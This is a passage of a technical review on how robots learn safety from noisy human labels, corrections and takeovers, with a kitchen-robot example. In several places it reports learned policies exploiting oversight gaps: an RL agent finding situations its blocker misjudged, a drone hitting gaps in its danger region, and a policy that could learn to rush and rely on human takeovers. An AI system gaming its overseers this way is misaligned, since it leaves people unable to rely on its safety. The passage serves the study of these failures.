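| Four-legged walker | 16.3 | 15.9 | 24.4 | 17.2 |
| Four-legged runner | 23.0 | 21.0 | 18.8 | 25.8 |
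| Car | 21.4 | 17.8 | 11.7 | 27.4 |

They conclude that the method is robust to moderate noise, which fits three of the four robots, but the hopper exceeded its limit at every noise level. Results varied widely between training runs, so some policies may have exceeded the limit even when the average didn't. Wrong labels also tended to make the robots more cautious, and the runner's reward fell from 494 to 310 at the highest noise level. In a small trial with real labels, a two-legged figure had to stay upright, and a person labeled 100 recordings of it for each training run. The resulting policies kept it upright in 67 percent of test runs, compared with 50 percent for Chirra and colleagues' method.

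### Why the errors don't stay random

A random-flip model assumes that labellers are equally likely to make a mistake in every situation. If they miss more danger in some situations than in others, training can push the robot toward those situations. Suppose the arm has two routes past the cook. Labellers miss 10 percent of the dangerous steps in front of the cook, where the camera sees everything, and 60 percent of those behind the cook's back. If four-fifths of the dangerous steps in the recordings happen in front, the overall miss rate is 20 percent, and the formula gives a true cost of 31.25. But a dangerous step behind the cook adds less than half as much to the measured cost as one in front, so training can favour the route behind. If all the dangerous steps end up there, the same budget of 25 allows a true cost of 62.5, even though the miss rate on each route has not changed.

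Human errors plausibly do follow such patterns. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, gives the example of a teacher who doesn't understand how far a robot's joints can bend, and so praises short paths that force the arm against its limits but judges everything else correctly. Their algorithm compares the feedback on each action with the total reward at the end of the attempt, then keeps, discards or reverses the feedback. In simulation, it matched or improved on the ordinary use of feedback in at least 83 percent of the settings tested. However, it needs a reward that is known to be correct. For safety labels, that would mean a trusted measure of harm, which would make the labels largely unnecessary.

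The miss rate may also rise as training succeeds, because danger becomes rarer and people overlook rare things more often than common ones. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it affects trained radiologists, airport baggage screeners and drivers, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* extends the finding to severe road hazards, and *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* notes that the effect tends to be larger when hazards are very rare. Half the clips a labeller sees might contain danger at the start of training, and only one in a hundred at the end. If the miss rate m rises from 0.2 to 0.4 over that period, the true cost allowed by a budget of 25 rises from 31.25 to 41.7.

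These studies tested people looking at roads, scans and luggage, so the size of the effect for robot videos is a guess. Engineers could measure it by mixing in clips they already know are dangerous and counting how many the labellers miss.

### A region of suspected danger

None of the methods so far puts a number on how much danger the learned cost leaves out. Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, get such a number from a few dozen unsafe runs. A person watches recordings of a finished policy and stops each one when it first becomes unsafe. The state at that moment is an error state. With N error states and a tolerated miss rate ε, the method works as follows:

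1. For each error state, measure the distance to the nearest other error state.
2. Sort these N distances and take the k-th smallest as the radius r, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, the same rank as for the circle around the cook's hand.
3. Treat every state within r of any error state as suspected unsafe.

For N = 25 and ε = 5 percent, k is 25, so r is the largest of the distances. Feldman and colleagues prove that the region contains the next error state with a probability between 1 − ε and 1 − ε + 2/(N + 1). Conformal prediction usually needs separate data for calibration, but this method uses the same error states to draw the region and to calibrate it, which matters when there are only 25.

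An alarm goes off whenever the robot enters the region. At most a fraction ε of the runs that the person would have stopped pass without an alarm. If a fraction β of all runs is unsafe, at most εβ of all runs become unsafe without an alarm.

This guarantee has three weaknesses. The alarm may come only at the moment the person would have stopped the run, which leaves no time to react unless the labeller stopped the recordings early. The guarantee also does not limit false alarms, so a region that covered the whole kitchen would satisfy the theorem. Finally, the 95 percent applies only to runs this person would stop, so if the person overlooks a fifth of the dangerous runs, the guaranteed share of dangerous runs with an alarm drops to 76 percent.

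A single mistaken stop can also distort the region. If somebody stops a harmless run far from all the other error states, that distance becomes the radius around all 25 error states. With ε at 10 percent, however, k is 24, so the method ignores the largest distance.

To reduce false alarms, Feldman and colleagues use a second version of the score, which subtracts the distance to the nearest state from a safe run. This makes the region fit the dangerous places more closely. It also makes a missed danger more harmful, because the states from the overlooked run now count as safe and shrink the region where it should cover the danger.

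The first tests used a simulated quadcopter drone flown by model predictive control, which plans a short way ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The planner had no information about the pillars in the room, and 52 percent of its runs hit one. The warning system was given 25 collisions as data, with ε set at 20 percent. In 50 new runs, it halted the dangerous ones before any crashed. In 20 repetitions with fresh data, the share of crashes without a warning stayed within εβ on average. The simulator ended each run at a collision, so these results check the mathematics without testing how well a person labels danger.

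The second policy steers a drone through a gate using a camera. One member of the team watched 200 simulated flights and stopped 45 that seemed sure to miss the gate. The system compared compressed camera images instead of positions. Over 20 random splits of the data, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen ε for every compression method, and simple statistical compression gave fewer false alarms than CLIP, a large pretrained image model. So the method can work from images, though this test covered only one gate, one room and one labeller.

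### When the robot avoids the region

An alarm helps only if it leads to a useful response. Forbidding the planner to enter the region, the obvious response, lowered the collision rate only from 52 to 32 percent. The planner steered around the region and hit the corners of the pillars, where the region left gaps. The collision rate was 30 percent with a softer penalty and 50 percent with a learned safety critic, which was designed for much more data.

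This is the best evidence here that optimisation moves harm to places the labels don't cover, though these gaps came from having only 25 examples, not from human error. Once the robot avoids everything in the region, all remaining errors lie outside it, so the share of errors the region covers falls from 90 percent to 0.

Feldman and colleagues had more success by leaving the policy alone until its plan entered the region, then steering the drone towards a recorded safe run. Until the alarm, the policy behaves exactly as it did in the recordings, so the calibration still holds. In the same comparison, this reduced collisions to 14 percent. If every rescue after an alarm succeeded, the collision rate would be only εβ, or 5.2 percent. Over a longer series of simulated runs, the rate came close to εβ.

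The team then tried the method on a real quadcopter. One member watched 100 simulated flights and marked 52 as unsafe, for example because the drone passed too low over a table or flew through a ladder. The team set ε to 0.096 to bring the unsafe share down to about 5 percent. In 30 flights, five for each of six combinations of start and goal, the drone flew higher over the table and no longer went through the ladder. Its danger score occasionally crossed the alarm threshold, which hadn't happened in simulation.

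These flights show that the method can run on hardware, but they can't confirm the 5 percent figure. Even 30 flights without a failure would be consistent with a true failure rate of nearly 10 percent. The comparison with the original policy also came from simulation, so the size of the improvement on the real machine is unknown.

### When the failures change

The guarantee assumes that future error states come from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Let D be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of error states. Feldman and colleagues apply an existing theorem on conformal prediction to show that

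coverage ≥ 1 − ε − (N/(N + 1)) × (2D − D²)

(The theorem appears in the preprint with "at most" where it needs "at least", but the proof in the appendix has the inequality the right way round.)

The term 2D − D² accounts for how much would change if the new error state swapped places with an old one. Each of the two states can be treated as a draw from the other distribution with probability 1 − D, so both can with probability (1 − D)². The probability that at least one cannot is 1 − (1 − D)² = 2D − D². The factor N/(N + 1) appears because one of the N + 1 possible swaps exchanges the new state with itself and changes nothing.

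For N = 25, ε = 0.05 and D = 0.1, the loss is 25/26 × 0.19, or about 0.18. This raises the bound on missed warnings from 5 percent to about 23 percent. More recordings from the old conditions don't lower the bound, which approaches 24 percent as N grows.

A distance of 0.1 is a small shift. If a quarter of the drone's crashes are against the upper pillars and the rest against the lower ones, and the upper share grows to 35 percent with nothing else changing, D is at most 0.1. But only the distribution of error states matters. If the drone starts from a new place but still reaches the same error states in the same proportions, the guarantee is no weaker.

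Feldman and colleagues tested such changes by varying how often the drone started in the upper half of the room. They built three regions, each with 25 error states and ε = 5 percent, from recordings in which none, a quarter, or half of the runs started in the upper half. When the recordings contained both upper and lower crashes, the miss rate stayed near 5 percent however the mixture changed in use. When the recordings contained no upper crashes, the miss rate rose as upper crashes became more common in use, and it came fairly close to the theoretical limit.

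The theorem's bound is thus far too high in one case and nearly exact in the other. If a quarter of the recorded crashes are upper ones but all the crashes during use are upper ones, D can be as high as 0.75 and the bound on missed warnings is 95 percent, yet the measured rate hardly changed. A handful of examples of each kind of failure was enough in this simple room. For the kitchen robot, a few recordings of knives, hot pans and children would probably be better than many of plates.

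### When people disagree

Gu and colleagues listed conflicting safety signals from people with different values as an open problem. Some of this conflict arises because people want different things from a robot, even when they agree on what is dangerous. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) studies this case. Each labeller compares recordings by adding up a personal reward and a shared penalty, K, for every unsafe step.

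If K is more than twice the length of a run times the largest personal reward per step, every labeller prefers every safe run to every unsafe one. A single model trained on unlimited data from all of them will then also rank every safe run above every unsafe one. This condition is demanding because a single unsafe step has to outweigh everything else in the run. For a 500-step unloading run with personal rewards of up to 1 per step, K has to be above 1,000.

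The pooled model's ranking can also become identical to one group's. Lin and Brown prove that this happens when the group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, which is at least half and sometimes nearly all. In their test, labellers with one goal contributed ten times as much data as the others. The model still scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also rewarded the majority's goal. If most of the kitchen's labellers prefer a slow robot, the robot will learn to avoid speed, even in tasks where speed is harmless.

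Their solution is to learn a set of skills that reflect the different preferences, then train a higher-level policy to combine the skills for a new task. Every skill already avoids the shared dangers, so the new task needs no safety labels. In simulation, this greatly reduced the safety cost, with task performance close to that of methods given the true cost. The approach depends on the labellers agreeing about danger. If a parent objects to knives behind a child's back and three flatmates don't, there is no shared rule for the skills to learn, and a model trained on everyone's pooled labels can reflect the flatmates' view just because they labelled more clips.

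To handle disagreement between two people about what is dangerous, Feldman and colleagues propose building a separate region from each person's stops and checking whether it covers the other person's error states at about the guaranteed rate. If both regions do, the two people seem to mean the same thing by "unsafe", and engineers can pool the data. Otherwise, the robot keeps both regions and treats their union as unsafe, which preserves the guarantee for each person.

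The paper describes this procedure but does not test it on two people. With only 25 stops from each person, chance differences could easily look like disagreement. The union also settles every dispute in favour of the more cautious person. That is reasonable for a parent and a flatmate, but each additional labeller can only enlarge the forbidden region, including by mistake. In a large household, the arm may eventually have no permitted path to the cupboard.

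## How should a robot read noisy corrections and preferences?

A safety label only marks a movement as dangerous, while a correction shows the robot what to do instead. When the cook pushes the arm away from a wine glass, the arm ends up in a better place, and the robot can also learn to keep its distance from glasses in future. But the robot has to infer this general preference from a single push, and people push carelessly, too hard, or for reasons that the robot's model leaves out.

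Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat a push as a choice among all the pushes the person could have made. Each possible push stands for a motion, namely the planned path bent smoothly through the point to which the person moved the arm. Other kinds of feedback fit the same scheme. Somebody who compares two recorded motions has two options, and so does somebody with a hand on the off switch, who can stop the robot or let it carry on. The Boltzmann model then gives the probability of each action a:

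P(a) = exp(β r(a)) / Σ_b exp(β r(b))

Here r(a) is the reward the person would give the motion resulting from action a, and the sum covers every available action b. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(β times its reward). With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model for comparing recordings.

The number β describes how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows, the person comes closer to always picking the best option. If one of two options is better by one point, a person with β = 0.5 picks it 62 percent of the time and a person with β = 3 picks it 95 percent of the time. The model assumes that people make large mistakes less often than small ones. The robot must also know which options the person had, and it usually has to guess. If the cook has a hot pan in one hand, he or she may be unable to make half the pushes that the robot considers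 possible. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

### One careless push

Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses about the cook's wishes, "keep 20 cm from the glass" and "keep 50 cm", and starts with even odds. The cook wants 50 cm but is busy with the pan and only nudges the arm. The nudge earns one more point under the 20 cm hypothesis than under the 50 cm one. If the denominators are the same for both hypotheses, the nudge multiplies the odds of 20 cm by exp(β). With β = 0.5 this factor is 1.65, so the robot gives the wrong hypothesis a probability of 62 percent. With β = 3 the factor is 20, and the probability is 95 percent.

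The same nudge can lead to a safe motion or a risky one, depending on how accurate the robot assumes the cook is. Suppose passing too close loses 5 points if the cook wanted 50 cm, and an unnecessary detour loses 1 point if 20 cm would have been enough. At β = 0.5, passing close has an expected loss of 1.9 and the detour 0.6, so the robot stays away from the glass even though it estimates that the cook probably doesn't mind. At β = 3, the expected losses are 0.2 for passing close and 0.95 for the detour, so the robot passes close.

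Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recommend erring towards a low β. They prove that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward remains among the best explanations of the feedback whatever β the robot assumes. If the person does make a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. With a low β, however, the robot needs more feedback to become confident about the reward.

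Measuring β is better than guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues had simulated people teach a known objective, then fitted β to how accurately they taught it. Twenty responses were enough. With very poor feedback, the fitted value led to much better inference than the common default of β = 1, and did about as well as the true value. The cook could calibrate the kitchen robot by pushing its arm to a stated distance a few times. The cook would have to repeat this for each kind of feedback, because choosing the better of two videos is easier than steering a heavy arm.

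A low β protects better against occasional slips than against consistent errors. If the arm is stiff and the cook's pushes always fall short, five pushes multiply the odds of the wrong interpretation by 12 even at β = 0.5, and by more than three million at β = 3. Ghosal and colleagues found that a fitted β still helps with many systematic biases, presumably because it keeps the robot from becoming overconfident.

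Even a careful push may show only an acceptable way out of a bad situation. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, therefore assume that a correction is better than the motion it replaces, but not that it is the best one possible. They also use its timing, for example by assuming that the person saw the robot's behaviour get steadily worse until they stepped in. On 876 corrections from 120 people, comparing the motions before and after the correction worked well for inferring the person's goal, and the timing worked well for predicting when people would step in. Combining the two did well at both, including for people not in the training data.

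### When the robot's model lacks the reason

Robots that learn from pushes usually score a motion by a weighted sum of a few features, such as its height above the table and its distance from a laptop. A push can only change the weights of existing features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) describes a person who pushes an arm away from her body. The robot has no feature for distance to people, but it detects a change in its distance to the table, so it wrongly learns to move closer to the table.

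A missing feature is a different problem from noise. Random errors tend to cancel over many pushes, but if the robot's model is wrong, every careful push away from the body can be further evidence for the wrong lesson. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues detect this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) by estimating β together with the weights instead of fixing it in advance. If the feature is missing, β comes out low for every set of weights, whereas some set of weights still explains a clumsy person's input fairly well.

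That calculation is too slow to run during a push, so they use a shortcut based on wasted effort:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the weight people put on effort. Suppose the only feature the robot knows is height above the table. If the cook pushes almost straight down, u² might be 10 and u*² might be 9, a difference of 1. If the cook pushes mostly sideways and the arm sinks a little, u² might still be 10 but u*² only 2. The difference is then 8, so the estimate of β is an eighth as large. The robot uses this estimate to calculate the probability that the push concerns a feature it knows. It learns less from the push when that probability is lower, and leaves its weights unchanged when it is near zero.

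In a study with 12 people, a robot arm carried a cup either too high or at the wrong angle, and participants corrected it by hand. In half the tasks, the robot lacked the feature they were correcting. Estimating β significantly reduced the error in the learned motion in those tasks and made no detectable difference in the others. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes to what the robot had been doing correctly.

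With this method, the robot doesn't learn from a push, but the method doesn't specify how it should act. If the robot is handling an object together with a person, Bobu and colleagues suggest that it stop and ask. If it is working alone near people, they suggest it may dismiss the push and carry on. Dismissing the push seems risky in a kitchen, because an unexplained push may be the only sign of a danger that the robot doesn't represent, such as a child under the arm. It would be safer for the robot to give way, stop, and leave the weights unchanged until somebody explains the push.

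The robot can also fail to notice that it lacks a feature. In another test, 12 people guided the arm to keep a cup away from their bodies, but the robot had no feature for the cup's distance from a person. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Adding features doesn't necessarily help, because more features make it easier to find a wrong explanation that fits. Bobu and colleagues think the remedy is more input from more varied situations, so that no single wrong explanation fits all of it.

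*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests another way to separate such explanations. The robot repeats the same motion in a virtual scene while the person moves the objects until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves only the laptop, the edit can't be about the robot's speed or posture. In a test with a laptop beside a harmless cup, none of the four models learned from corrections to the robot that only the laptop mattered, but one learned this from edits to the scene. Ngui and colleagues made the edits themselves, so it isn't known how well other people would do this.

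### When people push too hard

Many robots update their weights after every push by a fixed rule:

new θ = old θ + α g

where θ is the current estimate, g is the direction suggested by the push, and α is the learning rate. A harder push usually produces a larger g. Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, work out when such an update brings the estimate closer to the person's true preference θ*. With the error e = θ* − θ, the condition is

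α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0

For a single number, this means the step has to go in the right direction and be less than twice the error. Suppose the number is the arm's clearance from the glass, which is currently 20 cm, and the cook wants 50 cm. The error is 30 cm. If the cook pushes too hard and the estimate moves by 2.2 times the error, the clearance becomes 86 cm. The arm now takes much too wide a detour, so the cook pushes it back, and the estimate again moves by 2.2 times the error. The new clearance is 7 cm, which is closer to the glass than before the cook began teaching. A lower learning rate would prevent this, but people who push gently would then have to push many more times.

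StROL adds a correction ĝ to the learning rule g, so the robot learns from g + ĝ. A neural network trained in advance on simulated people computes ĝ. For each simulated person, the program draws a true preference from a list of likely ones, computes the push that would best teach it, and adds random error. Training adjusts the network so that as many of these faulty pushes as possible move the estimate towards the true preference. In effect, the robot learns the same thing from a range of similar pushes. A cap keeps ĝ no larger than g, so the person's push still affects what the robot learns.

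Mehta and colleagues tested the rule with 12 people and a real arm that carried a cup across a table with a plate and a pitcher on it. Before each of three tasks, the participants watched the ideal motion, and they then taught it by pushing the arm. The group's code repository, VT-Collab's *StROL RAL*, gives the averages. Regret is the reward that the learned motion loses compared with the ideal one:

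| Learning rule | Regret | Time spent correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Update only the feature that best fits the push | 4.90 | 2.50 s |
| Ignore pushes that the known features don't explain (Bobu and colleagues) | 2.42 | 2.22 s |
| StROL | 1.03 | 1.38 s |

StROL's regret was less than half that of the next best rule, and its correction time was 38 percent shorter. Both differences were statistically significant. With the other two rules, some participants gave up after a few pushes and left the robot with a poor motion. But the robot had every feature it needed in these tasks, so the study did not test the problem that Bobu and colleagues designed their method for. StROL can't supply a missing feature either.

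The rule also depends on its assumptions about people. In simulation, when the pushes were far noisier and more biased than in training, StROL kept its advantage on a robot arm but lost it in a driving task. When the simulated people's preferences did not follow the assumed list, StROL did about as well as the ordinary rules on the arm. Mehta and colleagues warn that too strong a correction to the learning rule would prevent people from teaching unusual preferences. If the list contains clearances of 20 and 50 cm, and a parent wants a full metre around a toddler, the robot may keep settling on 50 cm.

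### Asking about a neglected feature

People also leave things out. Someone who guides the arm through a whole motion to show how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass the laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own β to express this:

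P(motion) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ )

where φᵢ is the value of feature i and θᵢ is its weight. If the person pays no attention to the laptop, its βᵢ is near zero, and every possible weight for the laptop fits the demonstrations equally well.

The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. After a language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task, the method compares each remaining feature's variation with the variation produced by simulated people who did or did not attend to it. The robot then says "I am uncertain how to handle" the feature and asks for a new demonstration that focuses on it. When it combines the data, it relies on the new demonstrations mainly for the feature it asked about and on the old ones for everything else.

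In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five additional ones, this generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random features. Merker and colleagues then tested the question with 12 people and a real robot arm. Each person gave 18 demonstrations, some after the question, some after watching the robot's current attempt, and some with no guidance. The quality of the motions selected by the learned reward changed by +0.021 after the question, −0.016 after watching the robot and −0.018 with no guidance, on a scale where the best and worst available motions are 1 apart.

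The gain is real but small, and it comes from the weighting. When the researchers gave the same demonstrations equal trust on every feature, the result after the question was −0.017. When they applied the weighting in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. In practice, though, only the question justifies the weighting, because without it the robot has no information about what the person was attending to. The question did not reduce the participants' workload. Five participants preferred the question, five preferred watching the robot's attempt, and two preferred no guidance.

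Participants also interpreted the robot's question differently. When told that the robot was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some showed it how to work near the laptop at a safe distance, while others kept as far away as they could. The task was easier than it would be in a kitchen, because the robot always asked about the right feature and participants knew in advance that all four features mattered. A robot also can't ask about a feature that isn't on its list.

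### From a wrong objective to an unsafe motion

If the learned reward is wrong by at most ε for every possible motion, the motion the robot picks is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the robot may overrate its pick by ε and underrate the best motion by ε. Careful handling of noise can make ε small. But if the robot has no feature for a child's position, ε is as large as the effect that position should have on the reward.

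As with faulty labels, a cost budget doesn't help if the cost itself is wrong. Suppose the robot counts a cost of 1 for every time step its arm is closer to the glass than the clearance it has learned, with a budget of 25. It has learned a clearance of 20 cm, but the cook wants 50 cm. If the arm works 30 cm from the glass for 100 steps, the measured cost is 0, but the true cost is 100, four times the budget.

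The studies with people don't show how often this would happen, because they measured regret or reward, which combine all the features. A regret of 1 could come from tilting the cup slightly or from carrying it straight over the pitcher. Measures of error in a weight can also count too much clearance and too little equally, though only too little risks breaking the glass. Engineers could let a single push increase a clearance but require confirmation before a push reduces one. None of these studies tested such a rule, and if a household pushed often and seldom confirmed, the robot would end up keeping very wide clearances.

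## Can a robot learn safely from late or clumsy takeovers?

A cook who keeps having to push the robot's arm away from the wine glass may prefer to take the controls. A takeover can prevent an accident and also show the robot what it should have done. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) describes a typical loop. Every 0.2 seconds, the policy proposes an action, and the person either lets it pass or sends a different one. The program stores steps under human control in one memory and all other steps in another, then trains the policy on equal amounts from both. Within 15 minutes, two mobile robots trained this way learned to follow a person and to avoid collisions.

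While the person is watching, the robot's behaviour is a mixture of two policies:

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − I(s)) π(a | s) + I(s) π_human(a | s)

where I(s) is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. Any harm that engineers measure during training is the harm done by π_mix, but the household gets π. Suppose the policy heads for an accident in 20 of every 100 unloadings and the person prevents 19 of them. The log shows one accident in 100 unloadings, which may be well within the budget. If the policy has learned nothing from the takeovers, there will be 20 once the person leaves.

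How much the policy learns depends on when people step in and how well they steer. Peng and colleagues assume that human actions are optimal. In their simulated driving tests, however, the trained program that stood in for the human crashed in about 10 percent of its own episodes.

### When the overseer leaves

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried replacing a human overseer with a neural network. For about four and a half hours, a team member watched a program learn an Atari game, slowed down so that a person could keep up, and blocked every action about to cause a "catastrophe", such as losing a life in *Road Runner*. The program received a penalty for each blocked action. The team then trained a network, the blocker, to imitate these decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. To avoid missing a catastrophe, they could start with a blocker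 that stopped almost every suspicious action, then relax it until the program could learn the game.

No catastrophes happened in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, whereas programs without oversight caused more than ten thousand in each game. In *Road Runner*, where the dangers were more varied, the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000. Deaths continued because the program had found situations that the blocker misjudged, much as the drone found the gaps in its region of suspected danger. A filter that calculates from a model whether the arm can still stop would not depend on copied examples.

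The team also tested a program that still received penalties for catastrophes after the human overseer left, but whose actions were no longer blocked. Its catastrophe rate fell and stayed low but did not reach zero. In *Pong*, this was because the program forgot how bad catastrophes were and had to cause one from time to time to relearn it. The protection can therefore disappear even after the policy has learned from the overseer, so Saunders and colleagues keep the blocker on permanently.

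These conditions were favourable because the overseer could avert every catastrophe at the last moment without any skill at the game. In the kitchen, it may be too late to save a stack of plates by the time anyone sees it lean. Saunders and colleagues also calculated that using the method on other Atari games would take years of human labour.

### What a late takeover teaches

*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) summarises how takeovers later became a source of training data as well as a safeguard. In DAgger (2011), an expert gives the right action for the states the learner reaches. HG-DAgger lets the person decide when to take over, and the policy then imitates what the person did. HIL-SERL adds reinforcement learning, so the policy can also learn from its own successes and outperform the person. RLIF treats the start of a takeover as a penalty and doesn't need to imitate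 the person, so it works even if the person steers badly, as long as they step in at the right moments.

People can't reliably take over at the moment a robot makes an error. Suppose a robot arm runs at 10 control steps per second and turns towards a glass at step 20. The cook supervising it needs half a second to react, so the takeover starts at step 25. A method that penalises the step just before the takeover penalises step 24. If the policy has already started to brake by then, the penalty will discourage braking.

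Reinforcement learning can partly correct this because it carries penalties back to earlier steps. With a discount factor of 0.97, a penalty of 1 at step 24 is worth 0.97⁴, or 0.89, at step 20. After enough runs, the algorithm can learn that the turn caused the takeover, since runs without the turn don't end in one. But each run that ends in a takeover is a near accident, and learning is much harder if the delay keeps changing. If the takeover comes 3.3 seconds after the error, less than 0.4 of the penalty reaches the error, and the harmless steps in between all receive more of it.

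*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how much takeover timing varies. Two operators watched 100 videos of a VLA policy failing at various tasks, five times each, and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the takeover times differed by over a third of a second. For the less consistent one, 13 percent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. These figures leave out the time it takes to grab the controls, but an operator in the room may pay closer attention than somebody watching the same video for the fifth time.

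### Learning from inconsistent timing

If similar movements sometimes lead to a takeover and sometimes don't, a single average value for each action hides that variation. GAINS instead learns the distribution of returns, the discounted sums of future rewards. Two networks each estimate 25 points of this distribution, from the worst outcomes to the best, and training discards the most optimistic estimates. Before each step, the robot draws several candidate actions from its policy, averages only the lower part of each one's distribution, and executes the action with the highest average.

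For example, a quick reach past the glass might return 9 in 70 percent of cases and −1 in the other 30 percent, when somebody takes over. A slow reach always returns 5. The quick reach has the higher average, 6. But if the robot averages only the worst half of the outcomes, the quick reach scores 3, so the robot chooses the slow one. If it averages the worst 90 percent, the quick reach scores 5.7 and the robot chooses that instead. In the GAINS experiments, training went noticeably worse at 90 percent than at the usual settings of 50 or 70 percent.

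Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks and two real ones, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug. On the simulated box-arranging task, it reached 94 percent success, and they report leads of 44 percent over RLIF and 67 percent over HIL-SERL. They had added a success reward to RLIF because the original version learned mainly to avoid takeovers and soon got worse at a cabinet-opening task. On the real robots, GAINS reached over 90 percent success within 35 to 60 minutes.

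GAINS is also the only one of the three remedies whose tests counted safety violations. A violation meant the robot left its workspace, moved too fast or collided with itself. The final policy for arranging boxes had none. Without the cautious choice of actions, there were on average 28 more violations over all of training, and success fell by 13.4 percent. This is good evidence that caution about takeovers also reduces other unsafe behaviour, but it comes only from simulation. People decided when to take over but trained programs did the steering, so the tests covered late takeovers and not clumsy ones.

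The takeover penalty is also too small. In the simulated tasks, success earns 10 points and a takeover loses 1. With the method's discount factor of 0.97, a careful run that finishes after 50 steps has a return of 2.2. A rushed run that finishes after 30 steps but causes a takeover at step 10 has a return of 4.0 − 0.7 = 3.3, provided the policy can still finish the task afterwards. The robot would therefore learn to rush and rely on the person to intervene. A separate limit on takeovers would rule out this trade, whereas a penalty allows it whenever rushing gains more than the takeover loses.

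### Learning from clumsy steering

The other two remedies deal with the person's actions during the takeover. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, observed that operators are consistent in some situations and erratic in others. They all pick up a decorative knot in much the same way, for example, but fumble when they have to hang it on a small hook. Their method, SiLRI, maximises reward subject to a limit that varies by state:

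distance between π(s) and h(s) ≤ κ σ(s)

Here h(s) is the average human action in state s, σ(s) is the spread of those actions, and κ sets how strict the limit is. A neural network estimates h and σ from 20 demonstrations and all the takeovers so far. With κ = 2, the policy must stay within 2 centimetres of the human average where the spread is 1 centimetre, and within 10 centimetres where the spread is 5.

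To enforce the limit, SiLRI learns a multiplier λ(s) that grows while the policy is outside the limit and shrinks while it is inside. Training weights reward by 1/(1 + λ) and closeness to the human by λ/(1 + λ). In a cabinet-opening task, λ rose above 1 early on and later settled around 0.3, so closeness to the human had more than half the weight at first and about a quarter later, when the robot had enough experience of its own.

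Zhao, Jin and colleagues trained two kinds of real robot arm on eight tasks, including closing a bin, folding a rag and hanging the knot. SiLRI needed at most half as long as HIL-SERL to reach 90 percent success. On four tasks, they also moved the objects while the robot was working, with 15 trials per task. These are the success rates over all four:

| Method | Objects left alone | Objects moved |
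|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 72% | 22% |
| HIL-SERL | 42% | 20% |
| ConRFT (imitation and reinforcement learning with a fixed balance) | 58% | 33% |
| SiLRI | 88% | 68% |

Pure imitation did well when conditions stayed the same but recovered poorly when they changed. It also depended more on the teacher's skill. When a skilled and an unskilled operator each trained a robot to push a T-shaped block, SiLRI succeeded about 74 percent of the time. HG-DAgger, the imitation method, averaged 63 percent, and the lower end of its confidence range was 40 percent. This comparison is suggestive at best because it included only one operator of each kind.

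These experiments measured success, speed and the share of human control, but not harm. After a first severe deviation, operators were supposed to let the robot carry on until time ran out, and to step in early only if it had gone wrong twice in the same place, because very frequent takeovers had made the policies too dependent on help. The robot's mistakes were tolerable because a virtual box limited where the gripper could go. Following this procedure would be irresponsible if a person were also inside the box.

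The limit itself has a similar problem, because it depends on how consistently people act, not how safely. If everyone who steers the arm carries knives too close to the toddler, the spread is small and the robot has to copy them closely. If people panic and steer in all directions when the toddler runs up, the spread is large and the robot is free to follow its own value estimates, just when a mistake would be worst. The average can also be a bad action even if every individual action is good. For example, if half the operators steer left around a glass and half steer right, h(s) points straight at the glass.

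A person's aim during a takeover also affects how well the robot learns. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a real arm to move a sandbag and changed only the aim of the takeovers. When people steered the arm towards the task, SiLRI succeeded in 66 percent of trials. When they pulled it back to a safe region, SiLRI's success fell to 30 percent, while Mo and colleagues' own method fell from 68 to 52 percent. For each takeover, their method records the human action as preferred and the policy's action as rejected, and it relies less on this preference once the policy's own action seems as good. The robot therefore learns what to avoid without having to imitate the retreat as closely. SiLRI seems to learn worst from the takeovers that matter most for safety, since most people would pull the arm back if it came near a child.

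### Trusting some directions more than others

A person can be precise in one direction and careless in another. Somebody plugging in a phone charger might hold it at the right height every time but rotate the wrist differently on each attempt. SiLRI sets a single limit for the whole action in each state, so it can't separate the precise directions from the careless ones. *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates reliability for each dimension of the action.

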